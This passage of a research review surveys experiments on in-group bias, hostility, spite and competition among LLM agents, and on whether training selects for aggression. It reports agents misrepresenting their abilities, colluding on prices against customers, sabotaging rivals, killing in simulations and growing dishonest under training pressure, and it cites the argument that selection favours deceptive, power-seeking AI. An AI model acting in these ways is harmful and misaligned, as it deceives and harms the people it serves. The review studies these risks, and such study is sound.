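3. Each agent then makes a series of separate decisions about two candidates, one from each group. Chen varies whether the agent sees the log and the group labels.
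4. In the costless version of the task, the agent must give away all ten points. In the costly version it can keep as many as it likes.

Favouritism is the number of points given to the in-group candidate minus the number given to the outsider, so a split of eight and two scores 6. The label effect is how much favouritism rises when the agent sees the labels but no log. The history effect is how much it rises again when the agent also sees the log. Chen ran both versions on fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. Six of them show the range of results:

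| Model | Label effect, costless | Label effect, costly | History effect, costless | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.72 | 1.53 | −0.24 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

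Across the twelve OpenAI models with a substantial label effect, the median label effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 once the agent could keep points. The history effect grew under the same change, reaching roughly 3.5 to 8 points on eleven of the fifteen models. It had looked small when the agent could not keep points partly because some models already gave 80 to 100 percent of the points to the in-group based on the label alone, which left little for history to add.

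One sentence in the costless prompt, which told the agent that it would receive nothing either way, accounted for much of the extreme behaviour. When Chen deleted that sentence, the share of decisions that gave one candidate all ten points fell from more than half to a quarter. When Chen also let the agent keep points, such decisions disappeared.

However, the label effect fell partly because agents had fewer points to give away. An agent that keeps four points has only six left to divide, so the gap between the candidates shrinks even if its bias stays the same. In the test of wordings, agents that could keep points kept about four, and the label effect was about 2.6. If they were even-handed without labels, the in-group candidate got about 4.3 of the six points (72 percent) and the outsider 1.7 (28 percent). When agents had to divide all ten points between the candidates, the label effect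 of 6.2 corresponds to a split of 81 percent to 19. The bias therefore fell much less when measured as a share of the points given away.

The same arithmetic inflates the history effect, because agents with a history kept fewer points for themselves. They kept at most 2.8 on all but two of the OpenAI models, compared with 3.4 to 8.7 without a history. But this can't explain the largest effects. On GPT-5.6 Terra, the label and history effects add up to 10 in the version where agents could keep points, so an agent with a history gave the in-group candidate all 10 points.

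### Copying the group

History could produce favouritism in at least two ways. An agent might come to identify with its group, or it might copy what it has seen people in its position do. To separate these, Chen replaced the ten real rounds with scripted logs and measured favouritism in the costly task. Chen hid the candidates' labels, but the logs still identified everyone's group.

| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other group | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
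|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

After seeing a log in which members of its own group gave most of their points to the other group, every model favoured the other group. An agent attached to its own group should still have favoured it somewhat. After a log of even splits, favouritism almost vanished.

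In the script behind the last column, each group favours itself, but the particular insider the agent must judge has been stingy to it and the outsider has been generous. The eleven stronger OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, while the four smallest still favoured the insider. Showing the labels shifted some mid-sized models back towards favouring their own group, with GPT-4.1 moving from −1.62 to about +0.5. The label and the individual's record therefore have competing effects, and the label has less effect on models that keep better track of individuals.

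Another test explains why favouritism can persist after labels are hidden, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign of lasting group bias. Chen gave the two candidates new names so the agent could not look them up in its log. With labels hidden as well, favouritism fell to about zero on fourteen of the fifteen OpenAI models. The persistent favouritism had come from agents recognising the candidates. With labels visible, however, agents also favoured unfamiliar insiders over unfamiliar outsiders. On GPT-4.1 mini, history added 3.49 points of favouritism between two strangers, nearly as much as between familiar candidates.

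The scripts showed that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 conform as readily as most of the other models, although both had seemed at first to have no group bias. Astra divided the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies after the real rounds, but its agents had opened every game with an even split and so had never seen any other division. Claude Opus 5.5, which had also seemed unbiased, was different because it copied generosity towards the other group but hardly copied favouritism towards its own.

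Astra's case also suggests that labels matter more than their effect in the costly task implies. In the first round, agents have no history to copy, so only the label can lead them to favour their own group. Once a few agents do, the rest have a norm to follow. In most of Chen's later experiments, the first ten rounds used the costless task, where labels have the most influence.

Other tests support the conformity explanation less clearly. On fourteen of fifteen models, agents that moved to another group usually favoured strangers with their new label over strangers with their old one, which is hard to reconcile with lasting attachment. But on fourteen models, agents accepted at most a tenth of free offers to change group, even when the other group was richer. They mostly said that they stayed because their fellow members had treated them well. On several models, agents were also more lenient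 with insiders who cheated than with outsiders who cheated, by up to 4.3 points, which conformity alone does not obviously predict.

None of this is hostility, since the tasks let agents give or withhold points but never take them away, and no agent gained from an outsider's loss. Chen came closest to a conflict with a script in which the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group for five rounds. This had no consistent effect on favouritism, which rose by 2.4 points on GPT-4o and fell by 2.0 on GPT-5.1. When two members of the agent's own group were the persecutors, agents on most models kept eight or nine of their ten points and did not switch to giving to the other group.

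A public reprimand of the persecutors by the rest of the group repaired the damage best. On GPT-5.6 Terra, favouritism fifteen rounds later was 9.3 after a reprimand, 6.9 after the persecutors returned the points, 6.1 after an apology and 2.3 when nothing was done. Conformity predicts this order, since the victim learns from a reprimand what the group as a whole approves of.

### When the other group is human

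The most consequential group boundary a model draws might be between AI systems and people. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, tested this boundary with 64 agents running GPT-4o mini. Each agent chose one of thirteen columns in a table, and each column assigned points to two recipients. Columns below 7 favoured the first recipient, and column 7 was neutral. When the recipients came from different groups, the first was always from the agent's own group. In one condition, both groups consisted of agents. In the second, the prompt described everyone in the other group as human.

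The researchers used three kinds of table, which differed in how much the outsider lost for each point the insider gained. The averages for mixed pairs were:

| Table | Column 1: insider, outsider | Column 7: insider, outsider | Average column, agents as outsiders | Average column, humans as outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider loses twice the gain | 12, −21 | 0, 0 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| Outsider loses the same | 18, 6 | 12, 12 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
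| Outsider loses half the gain | 19, −14 | −2, −2 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

In the all-agent condition, the average stayed between 6.4 and 6.9 when both recipients belonged to the same group. The agents therefore favoured their own group over other agents, but not over humans. The bias changed sides when the researchers swapped the rows of the table, so it did not come from a preference for the left side.

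The bias did harm, since some outsiders lost points, but the pattern suggests that the agents' motive was to help insiders. An agent that wanted outsiders to do badly should have chosen column 1 in every table, and should have favoured it at least as strongly in the table where outsiders lose most. Instead, the agents were least biased in that table and most biased where an insider's gain harmed outsiders least. The size of the insider's gain can't explain this order by itself, because column 1 offered the insider 12 points more than column 7 in the first table and only 6 more in the second. One agent said it chose column 1 to support a member of its own group.

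Chen's objection that the agents gave up nothing by giving applies to this experiment. The prompt told them that they would receive no points in the trial, and removing a similar sentence had a large effect in Chen's tests. Chen also tested GPT-4o mini, the model used here, and its label effect fell from 2.72 points to 1.53 when giving required a sacrifice. Requiring one in this experiment would probably weaken the bias, though perhaps not by much, since this model's label effect was modest to begin with.

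The bias in the all-agent condition grew over repeated trials. The agents wrote reflections after each trial and read them later, so they may have been copying their own earlier behaviour. When Chen gave GPT-4o mini a log containing only its own past favouritism, the model favoured insiders by 4.5 points.

The objection matters less for the condition involving humans. If choices that require no sacrifice exaggerate the influence of labels, then finding no bias against humans in such a choice is fairly good evidence that the label alone creates none in this model. It is less clear whether the agents saw the groups as AI and human. Their profiles described them as pupils at a boarding school, with names, ages and hobbies, so they may have been playing human children who met other humans.

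### Agents that believe they are under threat

Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, measured hostility directly. They put 25 agents in a simulated town for three simulated days. They gave each agent a personality and an occupation, and randomly assigned it to one of two groups with no shared past. The agents otherwise planned their own days, moved around and talked to whomever they met.

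The researchers continually inserted beliefs into the agents' perceptions and memories. Some runs used the belief that the other group threatened the safety and resources of the agent's own group, which psychologists call realistic threat. Others used the belief that the other group threatened its values and traditions, which is called symbolic threat. A third set of runs combined the two, and in a fourth the inserted beliefs denied both threats. Another language model then read the log and marked every action that was hateful, violent or aggressive towards the other group.

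Over 40 runs, realistic threat increased hostile acts about twice as much as symbolic threat, with coefficients of 0.33 and 0.16 on a logarithmic scale. Their interaction coefficient was −0.15, so symbolic threat added almost nothing for agents already facing a realistic threat to their safety. Hostility peaked early in the runs and then declined. It was lower after hours with more peaceful contact between the two groups, but the study did not control which agents met, so part of this difference may arise because calmer agents had more peaceful contact.

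This is intergroup hostility, since the agents acted against members of a particular group because of a belief about that group. It is weaker evidence about competition, because the researchers supplied the sense of threat themselves instead of testing whether competition would produce it. A better test would make two groups depend on the same limited supply of food and see whether the agents came to feel threatened without being prompted to. The measure also counted only acts against outsiders, so it cannot show whether threatened agents became more aggressive toward everyone.

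Another 160 runs varied where the groups lived and how large they were. Separating the groups reduced hostility overall, but members of a majority of 20 were more hostile than members of a minority of five, especially when the groups lived apart. Nobody told the agents which group was larger. Chimpanzees also attack when they outnumber their opponents, but the comparison is loose because hostile acts in the town included shouted speeches and the attackers faced no risk of injury.

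The team also compared the model's internal activity when it wrote hostile replies with its activity when it wrote peaceful ones, and used the difference as a direction in which to push that activity. In new encounters that didn't mention a threat, pushing in this direction raised the average hostility of the model's replies from 1.6 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. The model therefore already had a hostile mode that was easy to trigger before anyone put it in a conflict. Pushing in the directions associated with the two threats had much smaller effects.

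### Competing to survive

Several other experiments set agents against each other without forming groups. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had four models debate research questions and social issues. In the competitive version, they told the models in the prompt that the debate was a zero-sum game with one winner and that the loser would be "removed from the platform". A language model scored each contribution for flattery, inflammatory language, boasting and personal attacks.

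The average score rose from 0.27 to 1.18 in debates on social issues and from 0.25 to 1.15 on open research questions. On factual questions it rose only from 0.07 to 0.19, perhaps because rhetoric helps little when a debater has to find a correct answer. Boasting increased most, followed by inflammatory language and then attacks on opponents. The contributions also got worse, with the factual accuracy of the essays on social issues falling from 0.50 to 0.26.

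This aggression is verbal and between individuals. The prompt introduced the contest and the threat of removal together, so it is impossible to tell which the models were responding to. A neutral judge who commented on the quality of each contribution reduced the score on social issues from 1.18 to 0.71, although the contest and the threat remained. In another version, the debaters voted on whose proposal was worst. Ma and colleagues found that scapegoating, in which debaters criticised opponents to protect themselves, increased as the rounds went by and debaters dropped out. Such a vote could also reward a coalition, but the debaters had no teams.

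Agents killed one another in a simulation of prehistoric foragers in *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025). The prompt gave each of eight agents one of four moral types. Selfish agents cared only about themselves, kin-focused agents about their relatives, reciprocal agents about those who shared their concern for others, and universal agents about everyone. All the agents could gather plants, hunt, share food, have offspring, rob and fight. The researchers recorded which types still had living members after 80 steps.

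When food was plentiful, kin-focused agents survived in six of eight runs and selfish agents in two. When food was scarce, kin-focused agents survived in none of four runs, selfish agents in one, and reciprocal agents in three. A few agents killed others in the scarce runs. Selfish agents attacked other selfish agents, reasoning that their targets would never help them and would compete for the same food. Kin-focused agents also struck first at selfish agents.

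The attacks among selfish agents are individual aggression and are evidence against group hostility, since the attackers chose victims of their own type. The attacks by kin-focused agents are closer to group hostility because those agents chose victims by type. But all agents could see each other's types, and type accurately described how an agent would behave. Avoiding or attacking agents known to rob others is different from attacking people over an arbitrary marker, such as the colour they wear.

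Zhou and colleagues think the killings help explain why selfish agents fail. But selfish agents survived in a quarter of the runs whether food was scarce or plentiful, which gives this explanation little support. The prompt also made these agents selfish, so the simulation shows how scarcity affects agents with that instruction but doesn't test whether scarcity makes agents selfish.

*The Energy Society*, from the group behind Tonini and Galke's team tournament, describes a survival game that gave agents an easy way to do harm. Five small models spent energy on every word they generated and earned it back by answering questions correctly. An agent whose energy ran out stopped until another agent donated some. The researchers varied whether the prompt told agents to maximise their own energy or everyone's.

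In the main experiment, agents with the selfish goal never donated. With the shared goal, one model donated on 29 percent of its turns, and the two largest models received 59 donations over five runs, sometimes from agents that later ran out of energy. In a separate experiment, an agent could spend 10 energy to make one question worthless to anyone who answered it. Agents did this four times, all with the same model and the selfish goal.

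That restraint would be expected when rewards are absolute. An agent told to maximise its own energy gains nothing by spoiling a question, and it loses the chance to answer one that day. The experiment would be a harder test if the prompt rewarded the agent with the most energy. Agents with the selfish goal did show hints of subtler self-interest. They more often advised several others to attempt the same question, which would force those agents to split the reward, while choosing a different one for themselves. As in the debates, the agents were not divided into groups, so the sabotage was aggression between individuals.

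### Echoes of the training text

Tajfel's experiments are standard in social psychology textbooks, so a language model's training data contains many descriptions of them. A model might identify the set-up and reproduce the published result. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg raised this objection in 2025 against an experiment in which pairs of agents tried to pick the same name for something, and the whole population gradually settled on one name. They showed a model the instructions and asked whether these resembled a known theory. The model identified a coordination game, recommended repeating any choice that had worked, and predicted agreement.

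Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, defended the original experiment. They found that models took the instructions to describe a game between two players, not a population. The recommended strategy of sticking to the first name that worked would also have prevented the population from agreeing, because different pairs would have settled on different names. When the researchers added a small minority that always used another name, it could overturn an established one, which should not happen if the agents were reproducing a known outcome.

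This defence works less well for experiments on groups. The naming game has no correct name to remember, but a model could remember the famous result of Tajfel's experiment. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that models may draw on research they have seen. In informal tests with another famous game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects, most models said they had relied on published research. The objection applies to both group experiments, because Wang and colleagues' columns closely follow Tajfel's method and Abdurahman and colleagues adapted their threat statements from psychological questionnaires.

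Chen's reversed script is the best answer to the objection that the models were reciting Tajfel's result. A model doing that would favour its own group whatever the log contained, but every model favoured the other group when the log showed its own group doing so. The models may still have learned the tendency to conform from human text, which includes accounts of famous conformity experiments and countless examples of people following those around them.

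The source of a bias may not matter much to anyone who deploys these agents, since imitated hostility can do the same damage as real hostility. But it matters a great deal for judging whether competition breeds aggression. If a prompt about survival leads a model to imitate stories in which people turn on each other, the aggression comes from the stories, and an agent that wasn't trained on them might respond to the same contest differently.

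The results can also depend on how the prompt is worded. Chen wrote the task in four ways, and rewriting it as plain prose reduced the history effect on GPT-4.1 mini from 3.77 points to −0.10. On the nine stronger models the effect stayed above 2 points in every version, so the finding is much more secure for them. Zhou and colleagues tried two rewordings and two other models, but these checks used the setting with plentiful food and mainly tested whether agents behaved according to their assigned type. The evidence for the killings comes from four runs with one model. *The Energy Society* used five runs per condition and warns that different wording could change the results considerably.

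Whether hostility appears can depend on the model. Abdurahman and colleagues first tried GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 in their simulated town, but these models refused to write negative behaviour between the groups or left it out, so the researchers used a model from Mistral with fewer restraints. The threat statements therefore produced hostility only in a model chosen because it would express hostility.

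## Does training work like selection, and does learned hostility persist?

The argument from ape violence to hostile machines is about training, but these experiments used language models that had already been trained. Premise 2 is that training resembles natural selection in the respects that produced coalitional violence, and premise 5 is that what agents learn in training persists elsewhere.

### What varies and what passes on

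Hammond and colleagues count as a selection pressure any force that decides which characteristics of a system thrive and which disappear. Gradient descent qualifies, and so do the choices of developers and users. But both differ from natural selection in ways that matter for group violence:

| | Natural selection | Gradient training | Choice by developers and users |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genes | The actions an agent tries | Models, prompts and training methods |
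| What passes on | Genes, with mutations | One set of parameters, slightly changed | Whole models, including what they have learned |
| Who counts as kin | Individuals that share genes by descent | Agents whose rewards the designer has linked | Copies of the same model, which spread together |
| Whether groups reproduce or die out | Sometimes | Only if the designer replaces whole groups | Products and companies can fail |
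| Who sets the environment | Nobody, though rivals are part of it | The designer, and the opponents in self-play | Customers, competitors and regulators |

Losing badly may leave an organism with no descendants, but a policy that loses continues training. The algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to make the losing moves less likely.

Natural selection and gradient training also differ in how late a behaviour's benefit can arrive and still have an effect. Births at Ngogo rose after the chimpanzees moved into their neighbours' land, up to a decade after some of the killings, and natural selection can favour behaviour whose benefit comes that late. Gradient training usually can't, so an agent is likely to learn to attack only if the reward comes soon. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004 percent of an immediate one, and rewards after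 the end of an episode count for nothing.

The larger difference is that ordinary reinforcement learning has no step in which one group replaces another. In Choi and Bowles's model, hostility spreads because the winners' children fill the losers' places. The simulated soccer players came closer, since agents that lost too often copied a winner's network. But they changed teammates from match to match, so no team could replace another. The evolutionary explanation of parochial altruism therefore doesn't apply to most training. Training still resembles evolution in a much weaker sense, because both favour whatever raises the score.

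### Copies with opposed rewards

Self-play is the hard case for the comparison, because the two opponents are as closely related as agents can be. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) trains language agents on two-player conversational games in which the winner gets +1 and the loser −1. Suppose the same model plays both sides. After a game, a standard update changes its parameters in proportion to

(+1) × g₁ + (−1) × g₂

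where g₁ is the direction that makes the winner's moves more likely, and g₂ the direction that makes the loser's moves more likely. The model learns to play more like the winner. If the update credited every move with the two players' combined reward, both factors would be zero and the model would learn nothing.

Natural selection does not favor clones fighting each other over resources. Under Hamilton's rule, relatedness between clones is 1, so a clone's loss counts as much as the attacker's gain. Taking one unit from a clone therefore yields a net benefit of 1 − 1 = 0, and any injury in the fight makes it a loss. Gradient training can still reward an agent for attacking a copy of itself. In hide-and-seek, a single policy controlled both teams, so the hiders that walled in the seekers were trapping agents with the same parameters as their own.

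The same thing happens when both players could gain. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models by self-play on three social dilemmas. In one, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins each round. Each coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 to the other, and the players exchange messages before each proposes how many to take. If the player who values the coins more takes them all, each player averages 50 points a round over time. If both always ask for all ten, they get five each and average 27.5.

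Models trained on their own points ended at 27.5 points. They told each other honestly who valued the coins more, then each asked for all of them. Models trained on the sum of both players' points reached 49.9. Sharing rewards changed how the players treated each other, but sharing parameters did not. In training, then, an agent's "kin" are the agents that share its reward, so a designer can make identical copies compete or unrelated models cooperate.

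This removes one biological reason to expect restraint, but a model that plays both sides still has no lasting out-group.

### Selection by developers and markets

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that selection also acts on AI systems outside training. A population evolves if its members vary, pass on their traits and differ in how widely they spread. AI systems vary, developers copy the successful ones, and companies and armies under pressure from rivals adopt whatever works. He expects the most successful systems to include agents that deceive people and gather power, because systems that promote their own spread at others' expense tend to displace those that don't.

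The philosophers Boudry and Friederich dispute that conclusion in *The Selfish Machine*. The disagreement is about how blind the process is. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs*, Boudry compares AI development to domesticating animals, arguing that developers can select for helpfulness and against aggression, just as people bred dogs to be friendly and obedient. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he grants that Darwinian selection produces selfish and aggressive creatures, and that it works as well in computers as in living things.

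Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and a computer scientist, hold a rival view but accept much the same division. Their paper *Evolvable AI* separates "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection happens through an open environment. They worry about the ecosystem scenarios. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want humans to keep complete control over the reproduction of AI systems, and they note that such systems could inherit traits acquired during use, which would speed up their evolution.

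Domestication offers only limited reassurance, because it shows that breeders can get what they select for, and people have bred dogs and cockerels to fight as well as breeding tame animals. If a customer wants a trading or military agent that beats its rivals, its developers may select for the same traits that conflict would favour.

Selection between companies is also the closest machines come to the group competition in the evolutionary models. All copies of a model spread or disappear together, so a model would hurt its own chances by sabotaging another copy of itself, but could improve them by sabotaging a competitor's model if nobody noticed. With a few dominant companies, this looks like a contest between a few ranked teams, in which the incentive to harm rivals is strong. But that is an inference from the structure of the market, not an experimental result.

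The experiments that do exist are simpler. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, gave 20 agents arithmetic problems to solve over 25 rounds. All the agents ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives. One round works like this:

1. Every agent earns 100 units for submitting an answer.
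2. In one market, a wrong answer brings a fine of 500. In the other, wrong answers are free, but each token (a word or piece of a word) that the agent writes costs 1 unit.
3. Agents whose balance falls below zero go bankrupt.
4. The program replaces each bankrupt agent with a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

In the first market, an agent has to be right 80 percent of the time to break even. The agents never learned the rules and received no feedback.

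| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Nothing in the second market rewarded wrong answers, but accuracy collapsed because selection favored models that write less of their working, and those models make more mistakes. In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder.

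This supports part of Hendrycks's case. Selection changed how agents behaved without any of them wanting anything, and it changed a trait that nobody was selecting for. Aggression could spread the same way if it went along with something customers want, such as persistence. The experiment can't show whether it does, because its agents never met and couldn't harm one another.

Agents that do interact in markets have developed other kinds of bad behavior. Pilgrim and colleagues cite one study in which agents bidding for contracts rewrote their own instructions and came to misrepresent their abilities, and another in which competing sellers cooperated against their customers by coordinating prices.

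### Ten generations of donors

Selection can also favour cooperation. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested this with models now several versions old. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds. In each round, every agent was paired with one it had not met before, and one of the two could give the other any part of its units. The recipient got double the amount given. Donors saw how generous the recipient had recently been. After each game, the six richest agents survived, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The experiment ran for ten generations.

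The richest half survived, so the agents were competing on rank. Giving units away lowers the giver's rank unless others later reward the giver. Even so, agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous on average over the generations. Those running GPT-4o became slightly less generous, and those running Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little.

The outcomes depended heavily on luck, which the averages don't show. Two of the five Claude populations never developed cooperation. Their first generations gave away 44 and 47 percent of their units on average, compared with 50, 53 and 54 percent in the three successful populations. Vallinder and Hughes suspect a threshold of initial generosity below which a population slides into mutual defection, but five runs are too few to establish one. Hammond and colleagues describe Claude populations as cooperating at a consistent 80 to 90 percent, which doesn't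 match the variation across these runs.

In a second version, donors could also give up units to take away twice as many from the recipient. Claude populations used this option in 0.06 percent of encounters and grew richer, while Gemini populations used it in 14 percent and grew poorer. With twelve agents ranked against one another, giving up one unit to take two from a single rival doesn't improve an agent's standing relative to the average, so rank alone is a poor explanation for Gemini's use of the option.

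It is also unclear how much of the change came from selection. Claude may write more generous strategies whenever someone asks it to revise one, and GPT-4o may write less generous ones. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Pilgrim's team added random replacement to their experiment for this reason, and accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent without selection, although the rise could be due to chance.

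Nobody appears to have published a direct replication with newer models. The closest study, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), compares 25 models at a single point in time on ten cooperation games. It again finds large differences, with GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash almost always defecting. Most models cooperated at least as much with copies of themselves as with other models. A cooperative model that plays itself is guaranteed a cooperative partner, so this is not necessarily favouritism toward kin.

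### How a useful attack could become a motive

An agent that has learned to attack because it pays may carry on attacking after it stops paying. Macé and colleagues, at the Center on Long-Term Risk, describe four ways in which training could produce spite as a motive in its own right:

- **Commitment.** Opponents give way to an agent if they believe it will accept heavy losses to hurt them. Training may then favour an agent that really does want to hurt them.
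- **A stand-in for reward.** If only the highest scorer wins, lowering other agents' scores raises an agent's chance of winning. "Make the others do worse" then predicts reward nearly as well as "win".
- **Imitation.** A model that learns from people who retaliate even when it does them no good may pick up the wish to retaliate.
- **Other failures of generalisation.** Training may leave a harsh tendency uncorrected because the situations that would expose it never come up.

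For example, two agents might cooperate because each would punish a single defection forever. Neither defects in training, so neither carries out the punishment, and training has no chance to weaken it. A single mistake outside training could then trigger the punishment.

The second route bears most directly on competitive training. Its general form is well documented in simple agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. "Go there" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward throughout training, so the agent never learned which one mattered. In a zero-sum game, "hurt the other side" and "help my side" are equally hard to tell apart.

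Whether such a motive would last is more speculative. Macé and colleagues think preferences may persist more than other parts of a policy, since a capable agent would try to preserve them. Zero-sum games at the start of training could matter a great deal if early habits set an agent's final goals, but the order of training would matter less if those goals depend only on the training objective as a whole. The researchers say they don't know which is true. The Center on Long-Term Risk has since moved toward language models, and its *Model Persona Research Agenda* puts more emphasis on how spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness emerge in a model's persona.

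### What carries over from competitive training

Behaviour can carry over to new partners, new tasks or later training, and the evidence differs for each.

The standard way to test trained agents with partners they have never met is Melting Pot, a suite that DeepMind researchers released in 2021. Hammond and colleagues recommend tests of this kind because an agent that does well among familiar partners may fail among hostile ones. But Melting Pot scores agents by the reward they earn, so an agent that attacks strangers needlessly could get the same score as one that merely plays badly.

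In a clearer result, Piche and colleagues found that greedy models stayed greedy with new partners even when they gained little from it. They paired the greedy models from Trust-and-Split with unfamiliar models that had learned to cooperate. The greedy models earned 50.6 points a round and their partners earned 17.5. Two cooperators would have earned 49.9 each, so greed gained the models less than one point and reduced their partners' earnings by about 32. This isn't spite, because the greedy models did gain, and their training had never penalised them for harming a partner.

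For new tasks, the most discussed study is by El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A model wrote two versions of each message, 20 simulated readers chose between them, and the model then learned from the version the majority preferred. In the variant below, it also learned to predict the readers' comments. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for harmful content:

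| Share of messages with | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading product claims | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| False campaign claims | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| False claims in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

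Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the prompts included instructions to stay truthful. The paper's headline figures, such as a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation, are relative increases from low starting rates.

This study's closest result to hostility between groups is a rise in populist rhetoric. In one example, the model called a candidate a defender of the Constitution before training, and afterward it wrote of "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". Readers evidently rewarded language that set one group against another. But the increase was only two or three percentage points, and the model attacked the candidate's opponents rather than its own.

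Two features of the design limit what the study can show about competition. First, the trained models were tested on new products, candidates and news stories but only in the same three tasks, so the study doesn't show whether the dishonesty spread to anything else. Second, both competing messages came from one model, so the loser was only a discarded draft and there was no rival to hurt. The pressure came from pleasing an audience, and a model that learned from readers' ratings of single messages might have become dishonest too.

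Other work suggests that which behaviors spread depends on the details of training. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), training on games such as Avalon made agents better at inferring hidden roles. They learned to sway other players' votes when the reward explicitly captured that effect. Competition between hidden teams therefore doesn't automatically teach every social skill that could help a team win.

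Models that learn from a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure computer code, sometimes behave badly on unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measures how far each test question lies from the training examples in the original model's internal representation. In all twelve settings, answers tended to be less harmful the further the question was from the training examples. If hostility learned in games follows the same pattern, it should appear most in situations that resemble those games, such as negotiations and auctions, and least in ordinary assistance. The deception that models learned in Werewolves is loosely consistent with this, since it reappeared in dialogues that gave the model a reason to hide something.

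The evidence on whether learned hostility would survive later training is thin and indirect. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) deliberately gave models particular preferences and then put them through further reinforcement learning that rewarded misbehaviour. A preference about cheese mostly survived, while a preference for American companies and products eroded. Persistence therefore varies between preferences, even within the same model. Because of this variation, and because both preferences were instilled deliberately, we can't infer whether hostility learned through competition would persist or erode.

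### Two questions without answers

Hammond and colleagues asked in 2025 whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance, and whether such effects persist after fine-tuning or in tasks unlike those used in training. They called these questions largely unanswered, which remains true.

Training language models on zero-sum games is now common. *SPIRAL* (2025), *GameSmith* and *Breaking the Impasse* all do it. Oddly, no published study seems to have tested whether models trained this way become more spiteful, or treat outsiders worse, in a different setting. The closest exception that Hammond and colleagues cite is a 2023 experiment in which repeated play and self-criticism made language models bargain more aggressively. That experiment did not change the models' parameters and used only one bargaining game.

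A direct test would need at least three copies of one model. The first would learn from its own score in a set of games, the second from its score minus its opponent's in the same games, and the third from puzzles without opponents. The third copy is needed because self-play also improves reasoning, and *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) finds that reasoning models cooperate less and punish less than other models. Without that control, researchers could mistake an effect of better reasoning for an effect of competition.

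All three would then play a new game in which they could give up some of their own reward to harm strangers, some with a former opponent's label and some with no label. Repeating the test after ordinary training as an assistant would show whether learned hostility persists, and the whole experiment could be run without a frontier model.

### Changing what training rewards

Researchers have proposed several remedies without waiting for the answers, and some have evidence behind them.

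The first is to vary an agent's partners. Weis and colleagues' agents learned to cooperate only when some of their opponents were simple programs with random rules, and Baker's randomly drawn soft teams had a similar effect. But the partners must differ in how they behave. When Piche and colleagues had models play against stored earlier versions of themselves, with no other change, every run still ended in greed, because older copies of a greedy player are mostly greedy too.

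A second proposal is a curriculum that moves from easy to harder kinds of cooperation. Hammond and colleagues reason that agents learn complex cooperation only where they need it, but can't learn it there unless they already have simpler skills. The evidence is mostly circumstantial. Hughes and colleagues' agents learned to keep voluntary contracts only after a stage in which the program made them propose random ones, and the Claude populations that prospered had begun slightly more generous. No study has compared a cooperative curriculum with the same tasks in random order and then looked for hostility.

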